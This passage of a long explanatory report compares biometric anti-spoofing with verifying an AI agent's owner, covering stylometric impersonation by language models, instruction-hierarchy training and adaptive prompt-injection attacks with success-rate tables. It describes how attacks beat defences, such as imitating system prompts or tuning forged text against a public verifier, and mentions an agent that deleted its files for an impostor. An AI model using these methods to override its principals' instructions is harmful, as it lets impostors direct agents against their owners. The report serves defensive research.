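Manufacturers responded with liveness checks, which look for signs that a living person is in front of the sensor. A fingerprint reader may measure the skin's electrical properties, and a face system may measure depth with a second camera or prompt the user to turn their head. The broader technical term is presentation attack detection, where a presentation attack is an impostor's attempt to fool a sensor with something like a mask, a printed photograph or a gelatin finger.

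The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 describes how to test these defences. Testers make several kinds of fake, present each kind to the system many times and count how often it gets through. They report the kinds separately because a system that stops every photograph may accept most masks, and an average would hide this. As with voices, the result covers only the kinds of fake that the testers thought to make. In a 2023 NIST evaluation of 82 face algorithms that worked from ordinary images, some detected two or three kinds of attack well, but none detected all of them.

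An attacker can also bypass the sensor by feeding a prepared image or recording into the system, as Schneier described for thumbprints. This is now called an injection attack. A liveness check then has no real skin or depth to examine, so the defence has to rely on analysing a file, as it does for voices. The person who offered to send the agent Doug a photograph to prove he was its owner would have had this advantage, since Doug would have received only an image. Certification bodies have begun to treat injection as a separate threat. Kantara, which certifies identity services, added detection of injection attacks to its criteria in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

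### The NIST rules

NIST's 2025 rules for US federal services ban voice comparison. They allow other biometrics only alongside a physical device, and they require services to offer a non-biometric alternative.

The rules set different error limits for strangers and for spoofers. A system may match at most one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone, and this limit applies to every demographic group. It should reject the right person less than 5% of the time. Tests should show that it accepts less than 7% of presentation attacks, or spoofing attempts. The rules require systems to detect these attacks for faces and recommend it for fingerprints and irises.

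So a system could meet the standard while accepting skilled forgeries up to 700 times as often as strangers. NIST allows a system with adequate protection against presentation attacks to accept up to ten failed attempts in a row before it has to slow the user down. A forger with a 7% chance of success at each attempt would have about even odds of getting in within ten attempts, if the attempts were independent. They probably aren't, because a badly made fake finger is likely to keep failing. But the calculation helps show why NIST requires something besides the trait.

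NIST limits biometrics for other reasons besides traits not being secret. Methods for cancelling and replacing a compromised biometric record exist, but few systems offer them. A person may also present a trait without meaning to authenticate, as when a phone's front camera captures its owner's face while they are doing something else. NIST gives no separate reason for excluding voice, although the test results since 2019 would be one.

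The rules bind only federal agencies, so private companies may still use voice. Hong and colleagues, two of whom work at the Chinese online bank WeBank, concluded that a voiceprint alone is unlikely to protect reliably and recommended combining it with other factors. A bank could still treat a mismatch in voice as a reason for a further check, as an agent might treat a mismatch in writing style.

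### What a trusted sensor and a held device add

Unlocking a phone with a fingerprint works well, even though fingerprints are easy to copy. The sensor is part of the phone, so an attacker can't send it a file without first breaking into the hardware or its software. The phone compares the finger with a stored record and, if they match, lets the owner use a private key that is also stored on the phone. An online service checks a signature made with that key and never receives the fingerprint.

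Under this arrangement, a perfect copy of Maria's fingerprint is useless to somebody in another country. They would have to steal her phone, make an artificial finger and get it past the liveness check before the phone stopped accepting fingerprints or Maria cancelled the key. Some people could do this to a particular target, but it would be hard to do to a million people at once. A central database of voiceprints or faces is more exposed, because an attacker who finds a way past the check can try it on every account from one place.

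EPIC, a US privacy group, had asked for this design for somewhat different reasons. In 2023 comments on a draft of the NIST rules, it argued that AI would make biometrics an increasingly weak guarantee of identity, and urged NIST to favour checks on the person's own device over remote ones. Under the final rules, comparison should happen locally. If a service compares biometrics centrally, it has to authenticate the sensor, or the device containing it, before taking a sample, and then protect its connection to that sensor or device.

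A service can authenticate a sensor by checking an attestation, a signed statement from a trusted party, such as the manufacturer, about what the device is and what security features it has. The attestation gives the service reason to believe that the image came from a real camera a moment ago, which it couldn't learn from the image alone. This evidence depends on the manufacturer's key and on the hardware resisting tampering. Both can fail, but a better voice or face generator doesn't weaken either.

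## Writing style as proof of identity

If the sender of a chat message hasn't logged in or signed it, the only evidence of who wrote it is its wording. Scholars have tried to identify authors by their style since the 19th century, at first mostly for disputed literary works, and courts in Britain, the US and Australia have heard such analysis as evidence. Much of this work assumes that each person has a stylistic fingerprint. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed the research in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* and concluded that studies haven't always confirmed this assumption. They still thought style could identify an anonymous writer, especially when there are few candidates.

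Some programs measure this fingerprint, and their record against imitators is a fair guide to what style could prove at best.

### How a program compares two texts

Authorship verification means deciding from style whether two texts have the same author. A typical verifier works much like a voice verifier, except that it measures the distance between the sets of numbers representing the two texts and accepts the claim that they share an author if the distance is small enough.

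The numbers may be counts that a person could check by hand, such as counts of punctuation marks, short runs of letters, or function words like "the" and "but". They may also come from a neural network trained on many authors, as a speaker encoder's do for voices. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared six such networks on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people, each review about 700 words long. With the best network, a version of LUAR, the average distance was 0.20 between reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. A threshold of 0.26 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. The two groups overlapped, but a same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96% of the time.

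Subject matter can mislead a verifier, because people who work on the same projects, like Maria and her colleague Tom, use many of the same words. A method called LambdaG avoids this by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels, which leaves mainly function words and punctuation. It uses Maria's known writing to build a model of which word or label she tends to use after the previous few, and builds similar models from other people's writing. It then calculates how much more probable the disputed text is under Maria's model than under the others. This is a likelihood ratio, like the one for a single writing habit, except that every word raises or lowers it a little.

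### How much text it needs

As an invented example, suppose each word of a genuine message multiplies the ratio by 1.01 on average. The ratio would be about 145 after 500 words, which is fairly strong evidence, but only 1.1 after ten words, which is almost none. "Delete last year's backups" has four words, and LambdaG's masking would leave only the possessive ending unmasked.

Researchers work with much longer texts. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) used 2,000 tokens of each Twitter user's known writing and 500 tokens of disputed writing. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) used extracts of about 250 tokens, which earlier work had identified as the minimum for a useful test. Verifiers still make many mistakes with several hundred words. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues,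 2025), verifiers trained on texts averaging 300 to 600 words, all written by people, were right about 88 to 91% of the time.

Verifying authorship is harder when the texts being compared are different kinds of writing. In 2022, PAN, a long-running series of contests in authorship analysis, set a verification task using texts of varied kinds and lengths. According to *Keep It Private* (2024), many entries did worse than a simple program that compared short runs of letters. An agent could easily face this problem, because the longest samples of its owner's writing may be emails or reports, while it has to check chat messages.

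An agent could join short messages, as Zeng and Nini did with tweets. Fifty ten-word instructions would make a 500-word sample. This might reveal that somebody has taken over Maria's account, but only after the fiftieth instruction, and a single false message among 49 genuine ones would hardly change the score.

### Imitation by hand

Zeng and Nini recall the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. The emails fooled some of them. Starbuck had noticed that Debbie often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists later found that he used them for a different grammatical function than she had.

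Software did worse in a 2009 experiment by Brennan and Greenstadt, described in *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*. They asked 15 people with no training in linguistics to imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Each participant read a 2,500-word excerpt from *The Road* and wrote about 500 words describing their own day, which took roughly 30 to 40 minutes. Three classifiers of the time had attributed 79 to 95% of the participants' ordinary writing to the right person, but they attributed 68 to 91% of the imitations to McCarthy.

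The test favoured the imitators because McCarthy's style is unusually distinctive and each classifier had to pick the most likely author from a handful of candidates. The classifiers had no option to reject every candidate, which a verifier for an agent would need.

*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) repeated a larger version of the experiment from 2012 and added a control group who didn't disguise their style. It measured how well imitation hides the real author, not how often it passes as McCarthy. With ten candidates, a standard classifier found the real author of 22% of the imitations but only 37% of the undisguised essays, so the earlier study probably overstated the effect of imitation.

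The classifier recognised only 37% of the control group's essays, even though nobody in that group was trying to fool it. The participants had supplied samples of their existing formal writing and then wrote something new on a set topic. Choosing among ten people is harder than checking one claimed identity, so the share it missed isn't a false rejection rate. But the result matters for an agent's owner because it suggests that a person's reports may be a poor guide to how they write elsewhere.

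### Imitation by language models

Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They tested emails, text messages and tweets with four kinds of prompt, ranging from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted three plans, voted on them, wrote five versions and voted again. Six verifiers then judged the results.

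Most of the scores indicated that the imitations were by a different author, and no prompt was consistently better than the others. The verifier STAR rejected the imitations firmly, while scores from another verifier, AdHominem, were often close to undecided. The verifiers were generally most confident about tweets and least confident about emails.

STAR and LUAR even rejected the imitations more often than they rejected ordinary writing by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to GPT-4o using a wider range of words and repeating itself less than the people it was imitating, whose styles include favourite phrases. Both verifiers may therefore have rejected text because it sounded machine-made, as well as because it didn't sound like the target.

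This is much less reassuring for an agent that faces human impostors. On the emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for ordinary texts by other people. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most about 59% of the ordinary texts and accepted at least about 41% of them as the target's. It could be good at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations and still accept many texts by people writing in their own style.

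Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models. From the Amazon reviewers they chose the 100 with the most consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one of them, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its LUAR distance from the originals was below the 0.26 threshold. These are the results for a prompt that told the models not to copy sentences or phrases:

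| Model | Imitations accepted | Sentences copied exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 17 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 1 |

People also repeat their own sentences; Gupta and Ishihara found 58 identical sentences in total when they compared one half of each person's reviews with the other half. Gemini 3 Pro copied sentences far more often, averaging at least three per review. With a simpler prompt that didn't forbid copying, it copied 743 sentences and succeeded 29% of the time.

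The average distance between GPT 5.2's imitations and their targets was 0.45, compared with 0.37 between reviews by two different people. By this measure, an impostor would have come closer to the target by writing the review without help.

### Studies in which imitations passed

Alperin and colleagues got a more worrying result with weaker models. They had a model rewrite stories by many fan fiction writers in the style of one of the five most prolific authors in their data, and counted how often this made a neural verifier accept a story it had previously rejected. The average success rate was 50% with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 55% with Mixtral, a larger model from the same family. The highest rate for a single author was 78%. The attacks needed little material, since three short extracts of the target's writing worked better than a larger collection for four of the five authors.

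Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested six models on writing by 400 people and found that the success rate depended heavily on the kind of text. Their experiment also had a useful control, in which the model received a summary of what to write but no samples of the person's style. For GPT-4o, their verifiers accepted these shares of the texts:

| Kind of text | With five writing samples | With no samples |
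|---|---|---|
| Emails | 96% | 85% |
| News articles | 95% | 93% |
| Forum posts | 64% | 57% |
| Blogs | 19% | 8% |

Without samples, GPT-4o had no information about the person's style, so imitation of style can't explain why the verifiers still accepted 85% of its emails. The verifiers compared each generated text with the human original from which the summary came. The two texts therefore had the same content, which may account for many of the acceptances. Adding samples raised the acceptance rate for emails by only 11 percentage points, to 96%. That figure is therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-4o imitates people. It is better evidence that an impostor who writes about the right things may get past a verifier that is sensitive to content, and many people in a company know what Maria's emails are about.

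### Why the results differ

The choice of verifier probably explains much of the disagreement. Two studies had GPT-4o imitate emails released during the investigation of the energy company Enron. Zeng and Nini's verifiers mostly rejected the imitations, while those used by Wang, Tripto and colleagues accepted 96%. Zeng and Nini used established forensic methods, some of which masked the content, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite an unrelated text. Wang, Tripto and colleagues trained their own verifiers and compared texts with matching content.

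The imitator's general ability doesn't explain the pattern. Mistral-7B, a much weaker model than GPT 5.2, succeeded about half the time against Alperin and colleagues' verifier, while GPT 5.2 never succeeded against LUAR. The shorter extracts may have helped Mistral by giving the verifier less evidence. More effort on the prompt made little difference in either of the 2026 studies of language models.

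Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one person's writing, might help more. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier work in which it made generated text more like that person's, but neither they nor Zeng and Nini tried it. Alperin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a much older model, and it succeeded about 44% of the time on average across the five authors, slightly less often than Mistral with prompts alone. Because the two models are so different, this result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning a current model would achieve.

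The recent studies also didn't let the imitator use the verifier's scores to improve its text. A determined impostor could do this, since anyone can download LUAR, just as the people who built fake voices for ASVspoof 5 could adjust their programs against trial detectors. If each draft had a 2.5% chance of passing, which was Claude Opus 4.5's overall rate, an impostor who checked 100 independent drafts would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. The true chance is probably lower, because some people are harder to imitate, so drafts aimed at the same person aren't independent. Even so, a low success rate per draft offers limited protection against someone who can test drafts in private.

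The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that simple prompting of the models tested mostly fails against good verifiers with several hundred words to examine. Gupta and Ishihara describe their results as a snapshot from December 2025 and January 2026.

### Copied phrases still pass

Gupta and Ishihara don't count Gemini's copying as genuine imitation of style. That is reasonable for their purpose, since repeating a person's sentences doesn't show that a model has learned how the person writes. But copying still matters to an agent's owner, because an impostor gets in if the verifier accepts the copied text, much as one might fool a voice check by replaying a recording.

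A second program that looked for copied sentences would easily have caught Gemini's long reviews, but it would work less well on instructions. Maria may send the same request for a report every Monday, so an exact match with an old message is often innocent. An impostor also doesn't need an exact match. In one of Gupta and Ishihara's examples, Gemini took a reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and replaced the company's name with "the developers". A similar change to one of Maria's old requests could make a harmless instruction damaging while keeping nearly all of her style.

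People who write consistently seem to be easier to imitate. For five of the six models, the more alike a person's reviews were, the closer the imitations came, and the effect was strongest for Gemini. An unusual style made no reliable difference. This is a problem for authentication, because consistent writers are also the easiest for a verifier to recognise. Since the study used the 100 most consistent reviewers, the models may be less successful at imitating people in general.

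### Owners who dictate or draft with AI

A verifier also has to accept the real owner, and AI writing tools make this harder. Alperin and colleagues had models paraphrase texts by genuine authors. The prompts that caused the most rejections told the model to plan its changes or vary its style. With these, the verifier wrongly rejected 83% of the fan fiction and 92% of a set of celebrities' tweets that it had previously accepted. With a plain request to paraphrase, which is closer to what someone might ask of a writing assistant, it rejected 23% of the fan fiction and 90% of the tweets.

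Light editing did less harm. On the fan fiction, the verifier still worked fairly well until paraphrasing had changed about half the text. Maria would probably keep her access if an assistant fixed her spelling, but not if it wrote the message from her notes.

Maria could supply AI-drafted messages as her reference samples, but the verifier might learn the assistant's style instead of hers. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers that distinguished human reviews from the six models' reviews with about 87% accuracy, even though every model was imitating particular people. If Maria and an impostor draft with the same assistant, their messages may resemble each other more than either resembles what Maria types herself.

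Dictation presumably causes a milder version of this problem, because the software chooses the spelling and much of the punctuation. Even typing into a browser's text box instead of a word processor can affect a person's style, according to earlier work that Wang, Juola and Riddell cite. An owner who both dictates and types might need separate samples for each.

### Whether an agent could use a verifier

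Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects one genuine message in ten, and Maria sends her agent 40 messages a day. She would face about four false alarms a day, and a real verifier would probably do worse on short messages like hers. If she loosens the threshold to reduce false alarms, more impostors get through. The verifier would be more useful on long messages, or in the background on a week's worth of writing. A mismatch could then prompt a request for a code. A match shouldn't replace the code, for the same reason a familiar typing rhythm shouldn't.

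The agent's own language model could also do the comparison. Wang, Tripto and colleagues call language models' performance on authorship tasks remarkable, citing a 2024 study by Huang, Chen and Shu. According to Zeng and Nini, that study also found that models verify authorship better when the prompt directs them to linguistic features. But Wang, Tripto and colleagues warn that a model's judgment is subjective and may be biased towards text it generated itself. Such a bias could help an impostor who drafts messages with the model the agent runs on.

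In the 2024 study, the researchers asked the models to judge authorship, but an agent in the middle of its work usually has no such task. Its position is closer to that of the people who received Starbuck's emails than to that of the linguists who examined them. Zeng and Nini warn, as do Gupta and Ishihara, that imitations that fail to fool a verifier may still convince human readers. They may also convince an agent that forms only a general impression of the style.

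A separate verifier such as LUAR also has an advantage over a language model that reads the message as an instruction, because an impostor can't persuade the verifier by stating that Maria has approved the request. In Hu's tests, an unsupported statement of that kind changed many models' decisions. An impostor can still adjust the writing to improve LUAR's score.

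## Training models to separate speakers, compared with the anti-spoofing record

An unsupported claim in a message can sway a language model, so developers have tried to train models to give each piece of text only as much authority as its role warrants. This training doesn't help a model tell Maria from Tom when both write as users, but it is the closest thing to spoofing protection that developers have built into models, and other researchers have tried hard to break it.

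### How developers teach models to rank text

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs all programs with full privileges, even those from strangers. Real operating systems restrict most programs. They proposed a similar ranking for instructions, in which the model follows the higher-ranked one when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this first attempt had three levels. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts, first by having it imitate good responses and then by rewarding responses that people would prefer.

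A defence called SecAlign uses preference training on pairs of responses to the same input, one that carries out the legitimate instruction and one that obeys a command planted in the data. Training makes the first response more probable relative to the second. The 2026 work on multi-level hierarchies extends this method to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily, so a tool output that overrides the platform's safety rules incurs a larger penalty than a conflict lower in the hierarchy.

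Marking text as trusted or untrusted needs no training. Spotlighting does this with special delimiters and tells the model which text to attend to. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in different parts of the input, and also trains the model on examples with commands planted in the data.

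A more basic change would be to give instructions and data separate embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. A word normally has the same embedding in a system prompt as on a web page. Separate embeddings would mark the source of every token, whereas tags mark only the start and end of a passage.

This training makes a wrong label more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on privilege escalation in harnesses, describes how training teaches models to give more weight to text inside a high-ranking tag. Ordinary training data has the same effect, because the assistants in it nearly always follow system instructions. If a harness then puts a stranger's text under the system tag, a well-trained model will trust it more than an untrained one would.

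### What models learn instead of roles

In most training and test sets, attacks appear only in the lower-ranking role. A model can therefore score well by refusing anything that looks like an attack, without learning to tell roles apart. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested for this with a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' approach. The system prompt set limits on what the model could do, and an added sentence told the model to ignore them. The model should have refused when that sentence was in the user's message, but not when it was in the system prompt, because there it came from the party that had set the limits.

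After the training, the model's refusal rate went from 100% to 99.8% in the first case and from 74% to 99.2% in the second. A system prompt that sets limits and then cancels them is odd, so some of those refusals may be reasonable. But the training made the model less sensitive to roles, although it was meant to make it more sensitive.

The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as a task or as material to work on. For instance, the system prompt might ask the model to classify a question that the user seemed to want answered. Because the examples contained no attacks, the model couldn't learn what attacks look like. After training, it resisted 90% of one set of attacks, up from 10%, but only 33% on two other sets, up from 4%.

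The model had partly learned which kinds of task to obey. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed, although it should have followed the other text. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the two 33% scores to 96% and 72%.

The model had also learned to obey whatever came first. On a simple password-checking test, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when a few general sentences, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, came before the main instruction. To rule out an effect of the sentences themselves, the researchers kept the words the same and changed only the position numbers that mark where each token is. The model still failed more often as the main instruction moved further from the start. This agrees with the probe results for gpt-oss-20b, which represented early text as system text even without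 a tag.

More training examples can correct each shortcut, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues expect models to find new ones. They instead put a large gap in the position numbers between the system and user text, so that each token's position number shows which side it is on. The model then separated roles better and relied less on the shortcuts. This method is similar to using separate embeddings and has the same advantage, because the sender can't control a token's position number. However, the model still has to be trained to use this signal to respect roles.

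### Adaptive attacks

A defence can withstand a fixed set of attacks but fail against one designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed against them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers used both automated attackers and people. In one method, a language model proposed a text, received the defended system's response and a score, and tried again, up to five times in a session. After many sessions, the researchers updated the attacking model to favour what had worked. In another method, a model repeatedly altered the most promising texts from a pool of earlier attempts. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

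These are the results of the automated attacks on defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted and untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains on planted commands | All cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on planted commands | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Over 90% |
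| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The benchmark's own fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two marking methods and 2% against Meta SecAlign. StruQ is meant to make a model ignore instructions in the data. The attacks that still succeeded against it mostly imitated system prompts, making the data sound as if it came from a higher role.

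Another defence, Data Sentinel, has a detector model repeat a secret key while ignoring the text it is checking. If the detector fails, the system treats the text as having taken it over. Nasr and colleagues found inputs that let the detector repeat the key but still redirected the main model to another task. The attacker did not need to know the key. Unlike a password, the key tests what a text does to a model, so it gives no evidence about who wrote the text.

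On a selection of the contest's challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together beat every challenge. This doesn't mean that each participant usually succeeded, but an agent open to the public also faces many people, and it can be compromised even if most of them fail.

Nasr and colleagues favoured the attacker because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail at all, rather than how often they would fail in practice. They allowed plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, gave the search program the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. They warn that testing "cannot prove that a defense is robust", and can only fail to break it. The results give little indication of the resources an attack would need, and the models they tested are now old.

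### Current resistance figures

Nasr and colleagues noted that, in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks had also failed. Generating new attacks against the model during training had worked, at least for attacks of the kind generated. OpenAI has since done something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it described in July 2026. OpenAI also said in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models already passed almost everything in the commonly used tests.

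OpenAI reports results for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and for indirect attacks, which hide commands in material such as emails and web pages. The figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Where a source gave the share of attacks resisted, the table shows the share not resisted.

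| Model | Date of the figures | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 0.01% | 2.87% |

These rates are far lower than those in the 2025 study, and the models couldn't simply have memorised the attacks from an old list. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so the test attacks may resemble the training attacks more than a new attacker's would. The company's separate tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden help from a model, give some reason for optimism. Half of the fixed prompts in those tests came from an attacker model that wasn't used in training, and Astra still refused at high rates. However, these tests measure whether Astra resists harmful requests from a user, which is a different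 skill from ignoring a command in an email.

Anthropic's models have improved too. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. Anthropic also ran its own tests of coding agents against adaptive attacks. According to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), 0.41% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the attackers and tasks were different.

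The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure to 57.1%.

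If those attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. It took 200, so some situations were apparently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts often failed for the same reason. Calculations that assume independence therefore overstate how quickly repeated attacks succeed. At the average rates above, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 330 independent attempts against GPT-6 Astra and about 24 against GPT-6 Sol. The real numbers could be much higher in some settings and lower in others.

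### What agents have in common with voice and face recognition

Agents and biometric systems both depend on signs that others can copy, and developers in both fields first reported excellent results against known attacks. The best voice detector in 2015 had an equal error rate of 0.4% on known attacks and 2.0% on new ones, a much smaller loss than Spotlighting's change from 1% to over 95%.

That comparison is too favourable to the voice detectors. The detectors hadn't trained on the new attacks in 2015, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat a particular detector. Even in 2024, the people who built the fakes adjusted them against trial detectors rather than the contestants' own. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence directly, which is closer to what a determined criminal would do.

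In both cases, the attacker has the advantage because the developer has to release a defence before knowing who will attack it. The attacker can then study the defence for weeks and needs to succeed only once. A weakness in a popular model may also let an attacker target many agents at once, as with a weakness in a central voice check.

More varied training has helped both kinds of system. Voice detectors improved with training on large outside collections of speech, and OpenAI's models improved after training against an attacker that kept changing. This is evidence that the defences can generalise to some extent, but it doesn't show how they will perform against a method that neither the developers nor their automated attackers have produced.

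### Where the comparison breaks down

A voice verifier starts from an enrolment recording, but most agents have no equivalent. They may have old messages from their owner, but nobody has told them to compare new messages with a chosen sample. An agent that accepts a confident, familiar tone may therefore be recognising how owners usually write rather than how Maria writes, and an impostor can imitate a typical owner without knowing anything about Maria.

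Text also has no equivalent of a trusted sensor. A sentence contains no trace of the keyboard it was typed on, so a detector has no physical evidence to look for, such as an echo or the edge of a mask.

An engineer can set a biometric system's threshold higher for a payment than for a balance enquiry, but most agents either act or refuse. Operators can tell an agent to be stricter, though the effect is hard to predict, as Hu's mixed results with model monitors showed.

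The biggest difference is that an agent receives the evidence of identity and the command through the same channel. A fake voice can fool a speaker verifier but can't give it a reason to skip a check. A message to an agent can imitate Maria and, in the same sentence, explain why the usual checks don't apply today. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks didn't look malicious and presented the harmful step as a routine part of the user's own task. Someone who checks only for suspicious language would miss these attacks.

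Agents also have options that a fingerprint reader lacks. They can ask questions, although an answer helps only if it depends on something an impostor doesn't know. They can also delay an action, such as by scheduling the deletion of Maria's backups for the next day and notifying her at every address they already have. An impostor would then need to control all those accounts or hope she doesn't look.

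Finally, an agent can seek confirmation through another channel, if that channel is separate from the one in doubt. The Discord account that Doug and Mira consulted was not, because it was the account in dispute. The address for confirmation should come from the original setup, and the harness should hold the action until the answer arrives. If the model decides when to ask, an impostor can try to persuade it that asking is unnecessary.

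### The missing false rejection rate

Agent studies usually report how often attacks succeed but not how often the agent refuses the same requests from its genuine principals, so readers can't calculate an equal error rate from the results.

In the GPT-3.5 experiment by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, the trained model refused nearly all of the users' overrides, but it refused the system prompt's overrides almost as often. The user results alone would misleadingly suggest excellent security.

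Some developers now publish figures on both sides, though not for the same requests. In 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5 Mini extra training on conflicting instructions and reported the following scores, where higher is better:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
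| Avoiding needless refusals, OpenAI's own test | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The model became better at resisting users who tried to override its instructions, with little or no increase in needless refusals. This is good evidence that a model can become more resistant without refusing more. However, its win rate against an older model in chat comparisons fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

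Other results show the more familiar tradeoff between stopping attacks and allowing harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Nasr and colleagues say that the separate detectors had higher false positive rates than the other defences. Catching the less obvious attacks would have raised those rates further.

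Needless refusal is also broader than false rejection. A model that won't answer a harmless chemistry question has refused needlessly, but it hasn't failed to recognise anyone. An agent's owner needs to know how often the agent refuses a dangerous but legitimate order, such as a shutdown, from the person entitled to give it.

Researchers could measure this with a monitor like the ones Hu tested, which answer "approve" or "refuse". With many models, the probability of each answer is available and could serve as a score. Researchers could send the monitor the same orders from owners and impostors, then vary the score needed for approval to plot false acceptances against false rejections and find the equal error rate.

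### Whether low attack rates are enough

One view is that attacks will soon succeed rarely enough for most purposes. OpenAI's figure for indirect attacks fell by a factor of about 18 between the August results for GPT-5.6 Sol and the September results for GPT-6 Astra. People already rely on many imperfect checks. Card companies, for example, tolerate some fraud because they can reverse a payment. If an agent summarises mail, books meetings and edits documents that have backups, an occasional mistake does little harm. Waiting until such an agent is perfect could be worse for its owner than the mistakes would be.

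The opposing view is that no attack success rate, however low, can justify letting an agent delete backups or send large payments because of what a message says. Suppose an attack on GPT-6 Astra succeeds 0.21% of the time and would bring in $100,000. Each attempt is then worth $210 on average to the attacker, while sending another email costs almost nothing. The people drawn by that return will also write better attacks than the average one in the test. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can make an attempt. Cross gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose data without any action by the user.

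NIST's rules allow a system to accept up to 7% of spoofing attempts, more than 30 times Astra's rate for indirect attacks. But the rules also require the person to present a physical device, so the security of the whole system doesn't depend on the 7%. Similarly, an agent with a low attack rate could be useful in a system that requires a code for large payments, even if the rate alone wouldn't justify letting the agent make them.

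The first view seems right for low-stakes work, and the newest figures make it much stronger than it was in 2025. For high-stakes work, the second view has another argument in its favor, which would hold even if the attack rates fell to zero. OpenAI's tests count an attack as successful when a user overrides the system or developer, or when text from a tool redirects the agent. The impostor who persuaded Ash to delete its files wrote in the user role and asked for something a real owner could have asked for. This meets neither criterion, so a model that ranked every role perfectly could still have obeyed.

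## How signed instructions and delegation records work

A digital signature can catch an impostor even when the message has the right role and style and asks for something the owner might well want. Since 2025, researchers and companies have proposed several ways to use signatures with agents. They disagree about who should sign and whether the model or ordinary software should act on the result of checking a signature.

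### Signing and checking

Maria's phone generates a key pair, which is two mathematically related numbers. The private key stays on the phone, while the public key can be shared with anyone, including the agent's harness and her bank. The phone uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message.

Several of the recent proposals use a signature method called Ed25519. It works with points on a curve and a rule for adding them. Everyone knows one starting point, B. The private key is a large random number a, and the public key is the point A = aB, which means B added to itself a times. A computer can calculate A from a almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a from A. In outline, the phone signs a message M in three steps:

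1. It derives a secret number r, which it uses for this message only, and computes the point R = rB.
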